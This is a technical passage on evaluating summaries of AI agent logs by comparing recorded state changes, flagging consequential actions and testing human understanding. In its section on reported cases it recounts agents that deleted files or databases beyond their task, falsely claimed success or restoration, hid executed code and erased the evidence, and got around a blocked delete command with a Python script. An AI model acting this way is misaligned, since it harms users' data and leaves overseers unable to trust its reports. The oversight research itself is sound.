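The time of the last snapshot matters too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that calculates the correct answer by replaying a reference solution in the agent's database, which it never restores. The benchmark's own score was right, but a separate program that read the database later found the reference solution's state instead of the agent's. An agent that said goodbye without writing anything passed the database check. Evaluators can catch this fault by running an agent that does nothing and confirming that the list of changes is empty.

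### The four changes behind the example log

Suppose a recorder had tracked changes to the calendar, the report and the mailbox. After the evaluator removed fields such as update times, four changes would remain.

| Object | Before | After | Event | Label that names the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's booking of Room 4B | Present | Deleted | 8 | None |
| User's booking of Room 4B | Absent | Created | 9 | Booked Room 4B |
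| Link access to the Q3 report | Only people added by name | Anyone with the link | 12 | None |
| Message to Dana | Absent | Sent | 16 | Emailed Dana the link |

The evaluator now compares labels and changes in both directions. To find false labels, the evaluator looks for a change that supports each label. The new booking supports "Booked Room 4B", which the log alone could not confirm, and the sent message supports "Emailed Dana the link".

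The wider link access supports the label "Shared the report with Dana" on a lenient reading but not on a strict one, because Dana isn't on the report's access list. The records therefore support all three labels on the lenient reading and two of the three on the strict one.

The strict reading is better supported here than it was with the log alone. A log may have failed to record that the agent confirmed Dana's address, but a complete copy of the access list would include her if the agent had added her.

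Checking each recorded change for a matching label reveals omissions. The labels name two of the four changes and omit the two that affect other people. Even on a lenient reading, nobody could learn from "Shared the report with Dana" that strangers can open it too.

These fractions depend partly on how the software stores its data. If the calendar kept one record per time slot with the name of whoever holds it, replacing the booking would appear as a single change of name. There would then be three recorded changes, and "Booked Room 4B" would describe half of one of them. It is better to report which changes have no accurate label than to rely on the fraction.

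On a larger task, a list of changes can be longer than the log. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, a tool that shows the operation behind a set of changes. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user sees the formula and an explanation instead of 500 highlighted cells. An evaluator can likewise count the 500 cells as one change if the same operation produced them all. A cell that the agent filled by hand should be listed separately.

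### Kinds of record and their gaps

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File and database differences | Objects that exist, and their stored contents | Anything outside the copied folders and tables |
| Application and server logs | Requests, replies and often the account that made them | What the service finally stored |
| Accessibility trees | Names and values of elements on the screen | Stored data, and anything off the screen |
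| Before-and-after screenshots | What a user would have seen | Hidden settings, and changes the screen doesn't display |

Differences between copies of files and databases are usually the best evidence, but the copies are rarely complete. *VeriEvolve* (2026), which builds automatic evaluators for agents, lists the gaps in its own copies. Those of a PostgreSQL database contain the rows but don't fully represent some object types and some large tables. In the note-taking service Notion, linked views and differences in how the software writes out a page can obscure or alter the state. For browser tasks, *VeriEvolve* has only the command record and selected browser signals, and some tasks leave no result it can observe.

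Server logs are useful when an evaluator can't copy the data. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) used them to look for unrequested writes. On tasks that required only retrieving information, an agent working through a terminal made such writes on 9 of 465 tasks, and one using predefined tools did so on 2 of 466. These counts come from requests and replies rather than the final state, so they would include writes that the service accepted and then ignored, and miss changes that the service made on its own.

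The absence of write requests is stronger evidence against a claimed change than their presence is evidence for one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that wrongly claim success, gives one of its model judges the rule that requests which only fetch data can't complete a task that needs a change. By the same rule, a checker can reject a label such as "Updated the customer's address" without a snapshot if the log includes every request and none of them writes data.

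An accessibility tree is the structured description of a screen that software provides for screen readers and similar tools. *D-GARA* (2025), a test of how agents cope with interruptions, uses a similar XML description of an app's screen. A person completes a task once, and the test's designer picks an attribute that marks success, such as the state of a "like" button. These attributes are usually more stable than the screen's appearance, and one rule can check every task of the same kind in an app.

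But a value on the screen may not have taken effect yet. *ComponentBench* (2026) requires agents to confirm some selections with a button such as Apply, Save or OK before they count. In one task, the agent must filter a table of invoices for late payments in euros and then press that table's own Apply button. In event 11 of the example log, Dana's address would likewise be visible in the sharing dialog, both in the accessibility tree and in a screenshot, although the agent never added her.

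A screenshot can also suggest that nothing happened when the service behind an application recorded the operation. *LiveUIBench* (2026) checks both what applications display and what the services behind them recorded. When the two checks disagreed, the service check usually passed and the visible check failed.

Still, a screenshot is often enough to refute a label. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of risky agent runs, includes a run in which an agent tells the user it has submitted an order that is still a draft. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that gave its final answer while the page showed a "pending" status. In the run where the log misreported the contents of a shopping cart, the browser showed them correctly. It therefore makes sense to check labels against stored data where the evaluator can get it, and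 against screenshots elsewhere.

### Reading changes from the log alone

Evaluators often receive only a log. Results from MAP, a tool by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, give some idea of how well a language model can infer what each event changed without snapshots. Averaged over 30 logs, MAP's labels for an event's consequence matched a human annotator's on 87.3% of events, and its labels for where the change happened, such as a file or a dialog box, matched on 77.3%.

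| Source of the logs | Consequence | Place of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A11y-CUA, sighted people | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| A11y-CUA, blind people | 86.9% | 79.4% |
| A11y-CUA, agent | 79.2% | 82.8% |
| AgentSynth, agents | 88.4% | 85.0% |
| AgentNet, people | 89.0% | 69.6% |
| All | 87.3% | 77.3% |

This is good for a program that sees no screenshots, but it would produce about two wrong consequences in a log of sixteen events. If errors were independent and equally likely on every event, the four events that changed something in the example log would all get the right consequence only 58% of the time. Other counts in the evaluation imply that MAP identified the element acted on, the consequence and its place all correctly on about 74% of events.

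The average probably makes important changes look easier to identify than they are, because many events have obvious consequences. In a larger set of logs, moving the focus from one element to another accounted for nearly half of blind users' actions, and typing into a text area accounted for more than a quarter of the agent's. The evaluation has no separate figure for deletions, so a program could miss most of them and still score well.

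MAP also describes effects on the interface, not on stored data. Its list of consequences includes "delete", "save" and "create", but not "send" or "share". For event 16, the closest entry would probably be "confirm", which doesn't distinguish a sent message from a closed dialog. For event 12, it might be "toggle" or "confirm", neither of which shows who can now open the report.

Events with no recorded consequence are also hard to interpret. They made up 5.7% of actions for an agent working normally and 16.7% for one using a screen reader. Some of these actions had no effect, but a key press can move a screen reader's focus without the log recording it. Inferred consequences are therefore useful for choosing which events to check, but they can't confirm that a change took place.

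### Benchmarks that grade by the final state

Researchers who test agents have the same problem as someone checking a summary, and many of them now grade tasks by the state the agent leaves behind. Pysklo and colleagues built copies of four services, Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and wrote 224 tasks for them. Each task comes with a list of assertions about which objects the agent should create, change or delete. Every change in the final comparison must match an assertion or involve only ignored fields. The score for a task is

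Score = clean × (number of assertions met)

where clean is 1 if the comparison contains no unexplained change, and 0 otherwise. An agent that books the right meeting and also deletes another one gets nothing.

Nine models from 2025 scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100 overall and fully passed between 29% and 76% of the tasks. Current models would probably do better. Missed changes and unwanted changes both lower the score, so it doesn't measure how often agents did something nobody asked for.

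An evaluator can adapt this rule to summaries by using the labels in place of the assertions. A summary passes only if its labels account for every change outside the ignored fields. The example summary fails because two changes have no label. The all-or-nothing score is probably too harsh for comparing programs on long logs, where most summaries would leave out some minor change. It is more suitable if the evaluator applies it only to changes that annotators flagged as consequential.

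*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a similar method for 507 customer service cases in areas such as retail and insurance. It compares the final database with a correct one, field by field, and rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. Separate checks cover requirements that can't be verified from the database.

Checking only that the right objects exist misses any extra ones. In a test run of *VeriEvolve*, the first version of an automatic evaluator accepted a result that contained eleven extra placeholder files, and an outside check then rejected the result. Similarly, a summary checker that looks up only the changes its labels mention will miss any changes the labels leave out.

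### Tools that show users what changed

Some tools show users the changes. For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. Interviewees were often unsure what the agent had changed, and one wanted "a summary of what is still there now" instead of only a log. The researchers then designed AgentTrace, an interface that groups events into a timeline and separately lists lasting changes, such as edited settings, installed software and programs still running. It also shows which files and accounts the agent touched, with what permission, and why.

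Twelve other people reviewed three agent runs with AgentTrace and with an ordinary chat summary plus a simplified log.

| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found (of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the clean-up plan (0–4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |

With the ordinary summary, participants often understood that the task had succeeded but missed edits to settings or programs left running. The improvement is large, but the study didn't isolate the effect of the list of changes, because participants had all five views at once. AgentTrace is also a mock-up that assumes someone has already recorded the changes correctly.

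*Rasoi* (2026) shows developers how the structure of their software differs between versions that a coding agent produced. Twelve developers used it for a week, and it helped them notice unexpected side effects and check whether changes stayed within the requested scope. However, the coding agent draws each version's diagram from the code. A validator checks the diagram file before the developer sees it, but an agent that misunderstands its own change could still draw it wrongly. Comparing the files themselves is a safer way to check labels.

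### State that recorders miss or misattribute

All four changes in the example log were made on remote services. A recorder that compared files on the user's computer would probably have found nothing, and an evaluator might have concluded that all three labels were false. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring the state in which agents work, handles local and remote state together and is designed to keep them consistent. To check remote changes, an evaluator needs permission to read the calendar, file and mail services, and some services don't provide a way to export all the relevant data.

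Services also have effects that aren't in the copied records. The copies of real services in *Agent-Diff* leave out notifications, which Pysklo et al. consider irrelevant to grading. In the example, the calendar may have emailed the colleague that the booking was gone, which a user deciding whether to apologize would want to know.

Other people may change the same data while the agent works. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents on tasks where the facts change during the run. In one task, the location of a clinic session changes during a request the agent makes after seeing the list of sessions, so the agent has to reopen the list to see the new location there. An evaluator who matched changes to events by time alone would attribute the new location to the agent, which had only opened a page. The account name in a service's log is better evidence, unless the agent uses the same account as its user.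 Giving the agent its own account solves this and makes later checks easier.

Reading a file or page leaves no difference between snapshots. Events 1–6 of the example log changed nothing on the list, so the snapshots can't confirm a label such as "Searched for the Q3 report". They also can't show whether the agent opened a confidential file during those events. Access logs can show this where services keep them. For web searches, HANSEL, a system by Zhang and colleagues, reopens the pages an agent relied on with the same search terms and filters. A user can then see if the agent never applied a filter that its summary implies. In a test with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time they needed for the tasks they completed correctly.

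Snapshots also take up space and contain private data. If the recorded state filled 2 GB, full copies before the run and after each of the sixteen events would take 34 GB. Saving one full copy and then only the differences avoids most of this. Privacy is harder to protect, because a calendar snapshot includes the appointments of people who never agreed to the check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues allow a record to keep a digest, a short code calculated from a value, instead of the value itself. By comparing digests, the evaluator can tell that a message or setting changed without storing its text, but can't read what it changed to. A digest is enough for the body of a colleague's appointment, but the evaluator needs the actual value of the access setting at event 12.

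## Finding consequential actions hidden under harmless labels

Comparing snapshots shows that no label in the example summary mentions the deleted booking, but doesn't show why. The log includes the click that deleted it, and the label "Booked Room 4B" is true. The program labels a step by what most of its events have in common, and most events in this step help to book a room, so the label leaves out the deletion.

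Scores that count events barely drop when a label omits a consequential action. Suppose an evaluator compares three labels for events 1–9 by coverage, the share of a step's events that the label accounts for.

| Label | Events accounted for | Mentions the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Booked Room 4B | 6 of 9 | No |
| Booked Room 4B by replacing a colleague's booking | 7 of 9 | Yes |
| Booked Room 4B and searched for the Q3 report | 8 of 9 | No |

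The label about the search scores highest because the search accounts for two events and the deletion for only one. The omission score that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used has the same weakness. It counts every action equally, and irreversible commands made up only 0.3% of the actions in their coding sessions.

Ratings of whole summaries can also hide the problem. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic summarizes sessions in which its models operate computers, to find users who misuse the models. Raters judged 98% of the summaries at least "mostly" complete. The paper gives no separate figure for sessions with deletions or payments, so the remaining 2% could include many of the sessions that mattered most.

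### True, false and vague labels

A checker who looks for evidence behind each label will find none for "Shared the report with Dana" but will accept "Booked Room 4B". They will find the deletion only if they also start from event 8 and look for a label that mentions it.

Vague labels are harder to judge. "Updated the room calendar" includes the deletion in a sense, but readers wouldn't learn about it from that label. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a constructed run in which a user asks an agent to remove the subtitles from a video and save them in a separate file. The agent saves the file, then deletes the original video as "workspace cleanup". "Cleaned up the workspace" would be a natural and arguably true label for that event. A label should therefore count as naming a consequential action only if it gives both the effect and the object, as in "Deleted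 the original video".

### Reported cases

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it made false claims about what had happened.

Three user reports in the collection come close to being examples of a summary that hides a deletion. One user reported that GitHub's assistant Copilot deleted a project's core code and then announced that it had completed the task. Another reported that Copilot erased a file's contents and claimed that no problems had occurred. A third wrote that OpenAI's Codex twice deleted files not yet saved to version control and falsely claimed to have restored them. Zhong and colleagues summarize each report in one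 line and don't reproduce the agent's full message. According to these summaries, both Copilot users got reassuring messages after a deletion, but it's unclear whether those messages mentioned the deletion. Codex evidently acknowledged that files were missing, so its message instead hid the failure to restore them.

A fourth report shows that when Codex asked the user to approve several commands joined together, it displayed only the first. The report does not establish that any of the hidden commands did harm.

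For some better-known incidents, the published account gives even less detail about what the display showed. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists three deletions but doesn't report what any summary or status line showed the users. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a period when nobody was supposed to change the code. In 2026, OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, and an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files in a user's home directory because it had misread a path. The OpenClaw user blamed a different kind of summary, the agent's condensed version of its own conversation history, which had lost her instruction to wait for approval.

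The experiment in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of omission because it recorded both the agents' actions and their final reports. Agents worked in folders where a file posing as a software module could run hidden code. The code ran in 62 trials, but the final report mentioned the security issue in only 13 of them. One agent claimed that the file had never run, although an independent record showed 19 executions. In ten trials, the agent had also deleted or overwritten the file that marked the execution, so the folder's final state would have misled anyone who checked nothing else.

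All of these cases involve final messages or approval prompts, not lists of grouped steps. They make it plausible that grouped summaries omit such actions too, but nobody has measured how often.

The reports also can't show how often users fail to notice harm. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed, 83% noticed immediately, but people who never notice a deletion don't report it.

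### Kinds of event that must stay visible

An evaluator can prevent some of these omissions by listing, before reading any summaries, the kinds of event they must mention. The table suggests rules to start from, which need adjusting to the software the agent uses.

| Kind of event | What a rule can look for in the log | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or overwriting | Delete commands; buttons such as "Remove" or "Replace" | A script that deletes files when it runs |
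| Paying or ordering | Checkout pages and payment tools | A free trial that charges later |
| Sending or publishing | Buttons such as "Send" and "Post"; email tools | Notices that a service sends by itself |
| Changing access or protection | Sharing settings; permission commands | Moving a file into a folder that others can open |
| Installing, or leaving something running | Package installers; new scheduled tasks; opened ports | Extra software that an installer brings with it |
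| Exposing data | Opening password or key files; pasting into outside services | A build program that reads a key file |

A search for consequential actions should cover overwriting as well as deletion, because it is just as common. Harmful writes made up 44% of the cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. The search should also cover changes to protection. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful side effects in coding agents, includes cases where the agent weakened system settings or made files writable by everyone.

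A list of risky actions written for one purpose can miss important ones when it is reused for another. Ning and colleagues built test runs from thirteen templates of risky behaviour, which cover file changes, system settings, and software that an agent runs or installs. None covers paying, sending a message or sharing an online document, which are among the main risks for an office assistant like the one in the example log.

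The list also shouldn't depend on what users think to ask about. The people Peng and Li interviewed about OpenClaw often worried about documents and access keys but not browser data, scheduled tasks or programs left running. In the later test of AgentTrace, readers of the ordinary summary often noticed obvious actions, such as installing a package, but missed quieter ones, such as opening a network port. AgentTrace helped most when the risky action was part of a task that had otherwise succeeded. "Booked Room 4B" is a similar case, since the booking did succeed.

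### Detection before grouping

The program should look for consequential events before it groups the log, while each event still has its own entry. MAP, the tool built by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, assigns consequences such as "delete" to single events before it forms steps, so a program with the same design could flag an event at that stage and keep the flag after grouping.

Rules that check an event's text are easy to apply but can be evaded without much effort. Many different commands can delete a file, including a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a safety filter failed because it judged the text of a command instead of its effect. In one, Codex could not use the usual delete command, so it deleted the files with a Python script. A rule that searches for the word "delete" would also miss event 8 of the example log, because the button is labeled "Replace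 existing booking".

Comparing the state before and after each event finds deletions however the agent made them and shows what disappeared, which is useful when the log contains only a shell command. *Holding Agents Accountable* points out that, in the case of the OpenClaw emails, a rule on shell commands could have flagged an unapproved command but not the emails it deleted. State comparison misses events that only read data, so the program should flag an event if either method detects something.

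Some harmful effects come from events that look harmless in the log. In one report, Claude Code changed a script so that it deleted 50 sound samples the user had selected over seven sessions. The log would show an ordinary edit and a later run of the script. In another, Anthropic's agent Cowork copied 110 legal documents that existed on the computer only as empty placeholders for files in iCloud, then deleted the originals. The commands look like a normal move, and a reader could tell that the copies were empty only from their size.

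### Keeping flagged events in the summary

Each flagged event needs either its own step or a mention in the label of the step that contains it. The label "Booked Room 4B, deleting a colleague's booking" meets this requirement without changing the step boundaries. The safest method is for the program to write a line for the event directly from the recorded change, for example "Deleted: existing booking of Room 4B". The labeling model can then phrase the rest of the summary freely, but it can't omit the deletion.

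Sumers and colleagues' system summarizes single sessions and then summarizes hundreds of those summaries at once. A rare event can drop out at either stage, so the program should also carry flagged events unchanged into each higher-level summary, in a separate list. As in AgentTrace, the list can give a short reason why each lasting change matters and, where appropriate, a reminder to inspect or undo it.

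AgentTrace's five kinds of information would also suit a flagged event. For event 12 of the example log, they might be:

| Part of the record | Event 12 |
|---|---|
| Action | Set access to "Anyone with the link" |
| Resource | The Q3 report |
| Authority | The user's account; no approval in the log |
| Trigger | The request to send Dana the report |
| Lasting change | Anyone who gets the link can open the report |

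The trigger is the hardest part to fill in, because the log may not show why the agent acted. Peng and Li include it because interviewees wanted to know what led to each change, but their mock-up doesn't show that a program could identify triggers reliably.

### Recall on consequential events

The evaluator should score these events apart from everything else:

Consequential recall = (flagged events that the summary names) / (all flagged events)

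By the list above, the summary should mention three events in the example log: the deletion at event 8, the change of access at event 12 and the message at event 16. The automatic summary mentions only the message, so its recall is 1/3. It is more informative to calculate recall separately for actions the user requested and actions the user didn't. Recall is 1/1 on requested actions and 0/2 on unrequested ones, because the program wrote labels that match the request.

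An evaluator who considers some events more serious can weight them:

Weighted recall = (total weight of the flagged events that the summary names) / (total weight of all flagged events)

If the deletion and the change of access each have a weight of 3 and the message has a weight of 1, the automatic summary scores 1/7, or 0.14. These weights are invented, and any others would also be debatable. Three annotators in Ning and colleagues' study labeled 2,264 actions and agreed very well on whether an action belonged to the task and, if not, what kind of deviation it was (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.84). They disagreed mostly about how severe a harm was, which is what the weights have to reflect. It is safer to set one weight for each kind of event in advance and to publish the unweighted recall and a list of missed events with the weighted score. Otherwise,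 a program could offset a hidden payment in its score by naming ten trivial deletions.

Consequential actions are rare, so measuring recall on ordinary logs takes a large sample. If 0.3% of actions are consequential, an evaluator needs about 20,000 actions to collect 60 examples. Ning and colleagues had the same problem, so they inserted harmful actions into harmless runs. A language model chose a suitable template, such as deleting a file, and a point where an agent might plausibly make that mistake. An agent then carried out the harmful action as a separate task. The researchers spliced its essential actions into the original run, replayed the run so that later screens reflected the damage, and checked the result by hand. An evaluator can summarize such runs and count how many of the inserted actions are named in the summaries. These actions may be slightly easier to spot than natural ones,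 since Ning and colleagues' detector found 72.5% of the agents' own errors in constructed runs and 66.5% in natural ones.

### Actions that no list foresees

A fixed list can't include everything an agent might do wrong, so an evaluator may also want a model that looks for any action the task doesn't justify. Ning and colleagues built DeAction to detect such actions and stop them before the agent carries them out. They count an action as off-task if it follows instructions from someone other than the user, has unauthorized or unwanted consequences, or can't reasonably contribute to the user's task.

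| Category | Labelled actions | Found by DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Following malicious instructions on the screen | 562 | 89.9% |
| Harmful behaviour through the agent's own error | 210 | 73.8% |
| Other actions irrelevant to the task | 228 | 67.7% |

The deletion at event 8 falls into the middle category, where the detector missed about one action in four. These percentages imply an overall recall of about 81%, which matches none of the four models in the paper's main comparison, so they probably come from a different run. DeAction also had to classify each action without access to its result, so a checker that works on a finished log, where the result is available, should do better.

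DeAction was poor at telling harmful actions from merely irrelevant ones. Of the harmful actions it flagged, it labeled only about half as harmful, so it caught and correctly classified about 36% of all harmful actions. A program that showed readers only the actions DeAction labeled harmful would therefore hide most of the harmful ones.

### False alarms

Showing everything the detector flags would create another problem, because many of the flags could be false. With the most accurate model, 89.9% of the flagged actions were really off-task, but almost half of the test actions were off-task. Based on the published figures, DeAction wrongly flagged about 6.8% of ordinary actions, or roughly one in every log of sixteen events. If only one action in a hundred were off-task, about nine out of ten flags would be false. In live tests without any attacks, DeAction used a faster model and flagged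 15.9% of all steps, some of them probably real mistakes. That was tolerable because the flags went back to the agent for revision, whereas a person would have to read the flags in a summary.

People who see too many warnings stop reading them, and Zhong and colleagues found signs of this with approval prompts. In 80 of their 290 reports, automatic approval contributed to the reported problem, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make a decision. Lines in a summary don't interrupt anyone, so readers can probably tolerate more of them than prompts, but their attention is still limited.

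Fixed rules can keep the number of flags low if they take context into account. *VeriHarm-Bench* contrasts similar actions that differ in scope. A user may want an agent to delete temporary files it generated, but not unrelated files in the same folder. A task may involve updating the settings of one service, but it usually doesn't involve weakening settings for the whole system. A program can apply the distinction about files without inferring motives, because the log records whether the agent created a file during the run. The summary can then group deletions of the agent's own files, as in "Deleted 14 temporary files it had created", and list each deleted older file on its own line.

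Letting a model leave out a consequential action because it judges the action to be part of the task is risky. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that shows agents which files each command changed and lets them undo the changes. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the task. A labeling model would probably misjudge the same cases, so its judgement should affect only how prominently the summary shows an action.

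### Actions that are harmful only in sum

Some actions pass every rule because each is harmless alone. Sumers and colleagues give the example of clicking a button on a website, which may be a test of the site or, if repeated often enough, fraud against advertisers. Users face the same problem on a smaller scale. One of Peng and Li's interviewees worried less about a single obvious mistake than about an agent that "quietly changed several things". In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, Codex deleted personal photos for two days.

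A program can keep running totals, such as money spent, people contacted, files deleted and accounts with access, and add a line to the summary when a total passes a limit. Forty $3 purchases would then appear as "Spent $120 in 40 purchases", even if no single purchase was large enough to flag. The totals should continue across sessions, because an agent may spread its actions over several days.

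Totals don't catch harmful combinations of actions, such as opening a confidential file and later emailing someone outside the company. A rule can flag that combination, but many of the matches will be innocent. Ning and colleagues leave harm that builds up over many low-risk actions to future work. Sumers and colleagues have a model look for patterns across summaries and cite typical examples. A person then reads the cited sessions and a random sample of the others, in case the model's examples are unrepresentative.

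## Testing whether people understand a grouped log better than a raw one

A reader can misunderstand an agent's run even when the summary has good boundaries, true labels and a line for every consequential action. They may skip the line about a deleted booking, or read "Opened the report to anyone with the link" without realizing that this includes strangers. Another reader may distrust a false label, open the step and find the mistake. The scores for boundaries, labels and coverage don't measure what readers understand, because they only compare the summary with a human grouping, the log or recorded changes. To measure understanding, an evaluator has to show summaries to people and ask them questions.

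### Three versions of the same run

The evaluator needs each run in three versions: the raw log, an accurate grouped summary whose steps open to show their events, and a copy of that summary with one planted error. Each person should see a run in only one version, because someone who has read about a deleted booking will look for it the second time. With three runs, each person can read one of each version, and the evaluator can rotate which run appears in which version from person to person.

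For the example log, the accurate summary could be the five steps that keep the two tasks apart. Deliberate errors can then be added to copies of it. Relabeling events 7–9 as "Finished booking Room 4B" creates an omission, relabeling events 10–13 as "Shared the report with Dana" creates a false label, and putting events 1–9 under "Booked Room 4B" creates a merge. Each copy should contain only one of these errors, because a reader who catches one mistake will probably read the rest more suspiciously.

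The agent deletes the colleague's booking in every version, so the evaluator can compare how many readers report the deletion. If more people report it after reading the accurate summary than after reading the raw log, accurate grouping helps. If fewer report it after reading the copy with the omission than after reading the raw log, the difference shows how much a wrong label reduces reporting. An evaluator needs both figures because an automatic summary will sometimes be wrong.

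Sixteen events fit on one screen, and most people would probably find event 8 by reading them all, so a real test should use runs as long as the ones users will have to check. The screen also matters, because the right amount of detail can depend on how much space a device has (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, 2026). According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers instruct agents beforehand, plan with them, watch them work and review the results. A summary can help with watching and reviewing, but the evaluator should test the two separately because someone who is watching has to notice a problem in time to interrupt.

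The questions should cover what happened, what changed and what went wrong. The most open question should come first, because a specific question such as "Did the agent delete anything?" gives the answer away.

| Subject | Question | Right answer | Likely answer of a reader who trusts the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Do you need to do anything as a result of this run? | Apologize to the colleague and close the link | No |
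| What changed | Who can open the Q3 report now? | Anyone with the link | Dana |
| What happened | What did the agent do when it returned to the calendar? | Replaced a colleague's booking | Finished the booking |

Some questions should be about the whole run and others about a single moment, because a summary may improve answers to one kind and worsen answers to the other. *AgentStepper* (2026), a study of a debugging tool for coding agents, includes 14 questions about a run in which the agent got stuck repeating the same edit. Some are about whether the agent completed its task, and others are about the feedback it got when it first ran a test script.

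The evaluator should grade answers against the log and the recorded changes, not the summary, and decide beforehand when "I can't tell" is a right answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues planned to mark every judgement as right or wrong, but realized during their study that "insufficient information" was a reasonable answer for several tasks.

### What to record

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) has a useful way of separating what people think they checked from what they did check. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and completed six programming tasks with an agent. Two tasks had no defect, two had a silent defect and two had a blatant one. The study distinguishes three kinds of oversight:

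- Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough people say they were.
- Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to look beyond the agent's first output.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with the planted defect.

For a grouped log, the matching measures are people's confidence, how often they open a step, and how many planted errors they catch. A test should also record how long they take.

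Evaluators need to count both the errors people catch and the accurate summaries they reject, because a reader who calls every summary wrong will catch every error.

Recording which steps people open shows whether they missed an error because they never opened the step or because they overlooked the error after opening it. In a made-up example, half the readers open the step with the planted error, 80% of those notice it, and nobody notices it without opening the step. Detection is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Making the events inside the step easier to read could raise this to 50% at most. If the label or a warning got 81% of readers to open the step, detection would reach about 65%.

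Comparisons of response time should include people who gave wrong answers. Each display leads to a different set of correct answers, so comparing times for only those answers may mean comparing different people or tasks of different difficulty.

Planted errors should also be rarer than they are in most published tests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), all participants supervised the same simulated day with the same descriptions of the agent's actions, which makes the three ways of granting permission easy to compare. But 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task, and people who see errors that often will probably search harder than they would at work. Realistic error rates make tests longer, though. If one summary in ten contains an error and each summary takes four minutes to read, a participant has to read for 40 minutes for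 each error they could catch.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose that 40% of readers catch a planted error with one display and 65% with another. If different people use each display and everyone judges one error, the number of people per display is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. With 0.40 and 0.65, the formula gives 61.4, so the test needs 62 people per condition, or 124 for two displays.

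Most published studies of agent logs had between 8 and 14 people. With 12 people per display, a test would find an increase in detection from 40% to 65% only about 22% of the time. It would have an 80% chance of finding a difference only if the better display raised detection from 40% to about 92%.

An evaluator needs fewer people if each person judges several errors. But four judgements from one person give less information than one judgement from each of four people, because a careful reader tends to be careful every time. The required number of judgements is therefore multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's judgements. With four errors each and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so the test needs 62 × 1.6 / 4, or about 25 people per display. Letting everyone use both displays can reduce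 the number further, because each person's results on the two displays can be compared.

A study with few participants can detect a difference in checking time more easily than a difference in accuracy, because each trial gives a time in seconds, while a planted error is only either caught or missed. This is probably one reason small studies often report faster checking but no clear change in accuracy.

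Twelve people are enough to find labels that need rewriting. If one reader in five misunderstands a label, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 12 will.

### Three studies of Magentic-UI

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

The study began by observing people as they used the interface for an hour. Each participant ran three tasks at once and then one of their own. Adding a pizza to an online cart went wrong in one of nine attempts, in which the participant believed the log's wrong count of the items. Listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site went wrong in five of ten attempts, and comparing annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent estimated a youth price it couldn't find. Only three participants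 noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

Some participants had doubts but didn't follow them up. One saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official site and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants could also change the plan and try again, so the failure counts reflect how people and the agent performed together, not how well anyone understood the log.

The researchers next compared three kinds of handmade summary of finished runs. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, the closest of the three to a list of grouped steps. The second was a short text whose phrases linked to screenshots. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each requirement the agent had met. Each participant judged three answers, two of which were wrong, with each kind of summary and could always open the full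 log.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the process | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The list of requirements looks much better than the flowchart, but each kind of summary had its own tasks, so the list's tasks may have been easier to judge. The percentages of wrong answers caught also come from small numbers: 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Even if one treats the judgements as independent, the difference between 9 and 15 has a *p*-value of about 0.08. Participants also went back to the original log eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, so the log may account for some of the extra wrong answers caught with the list.

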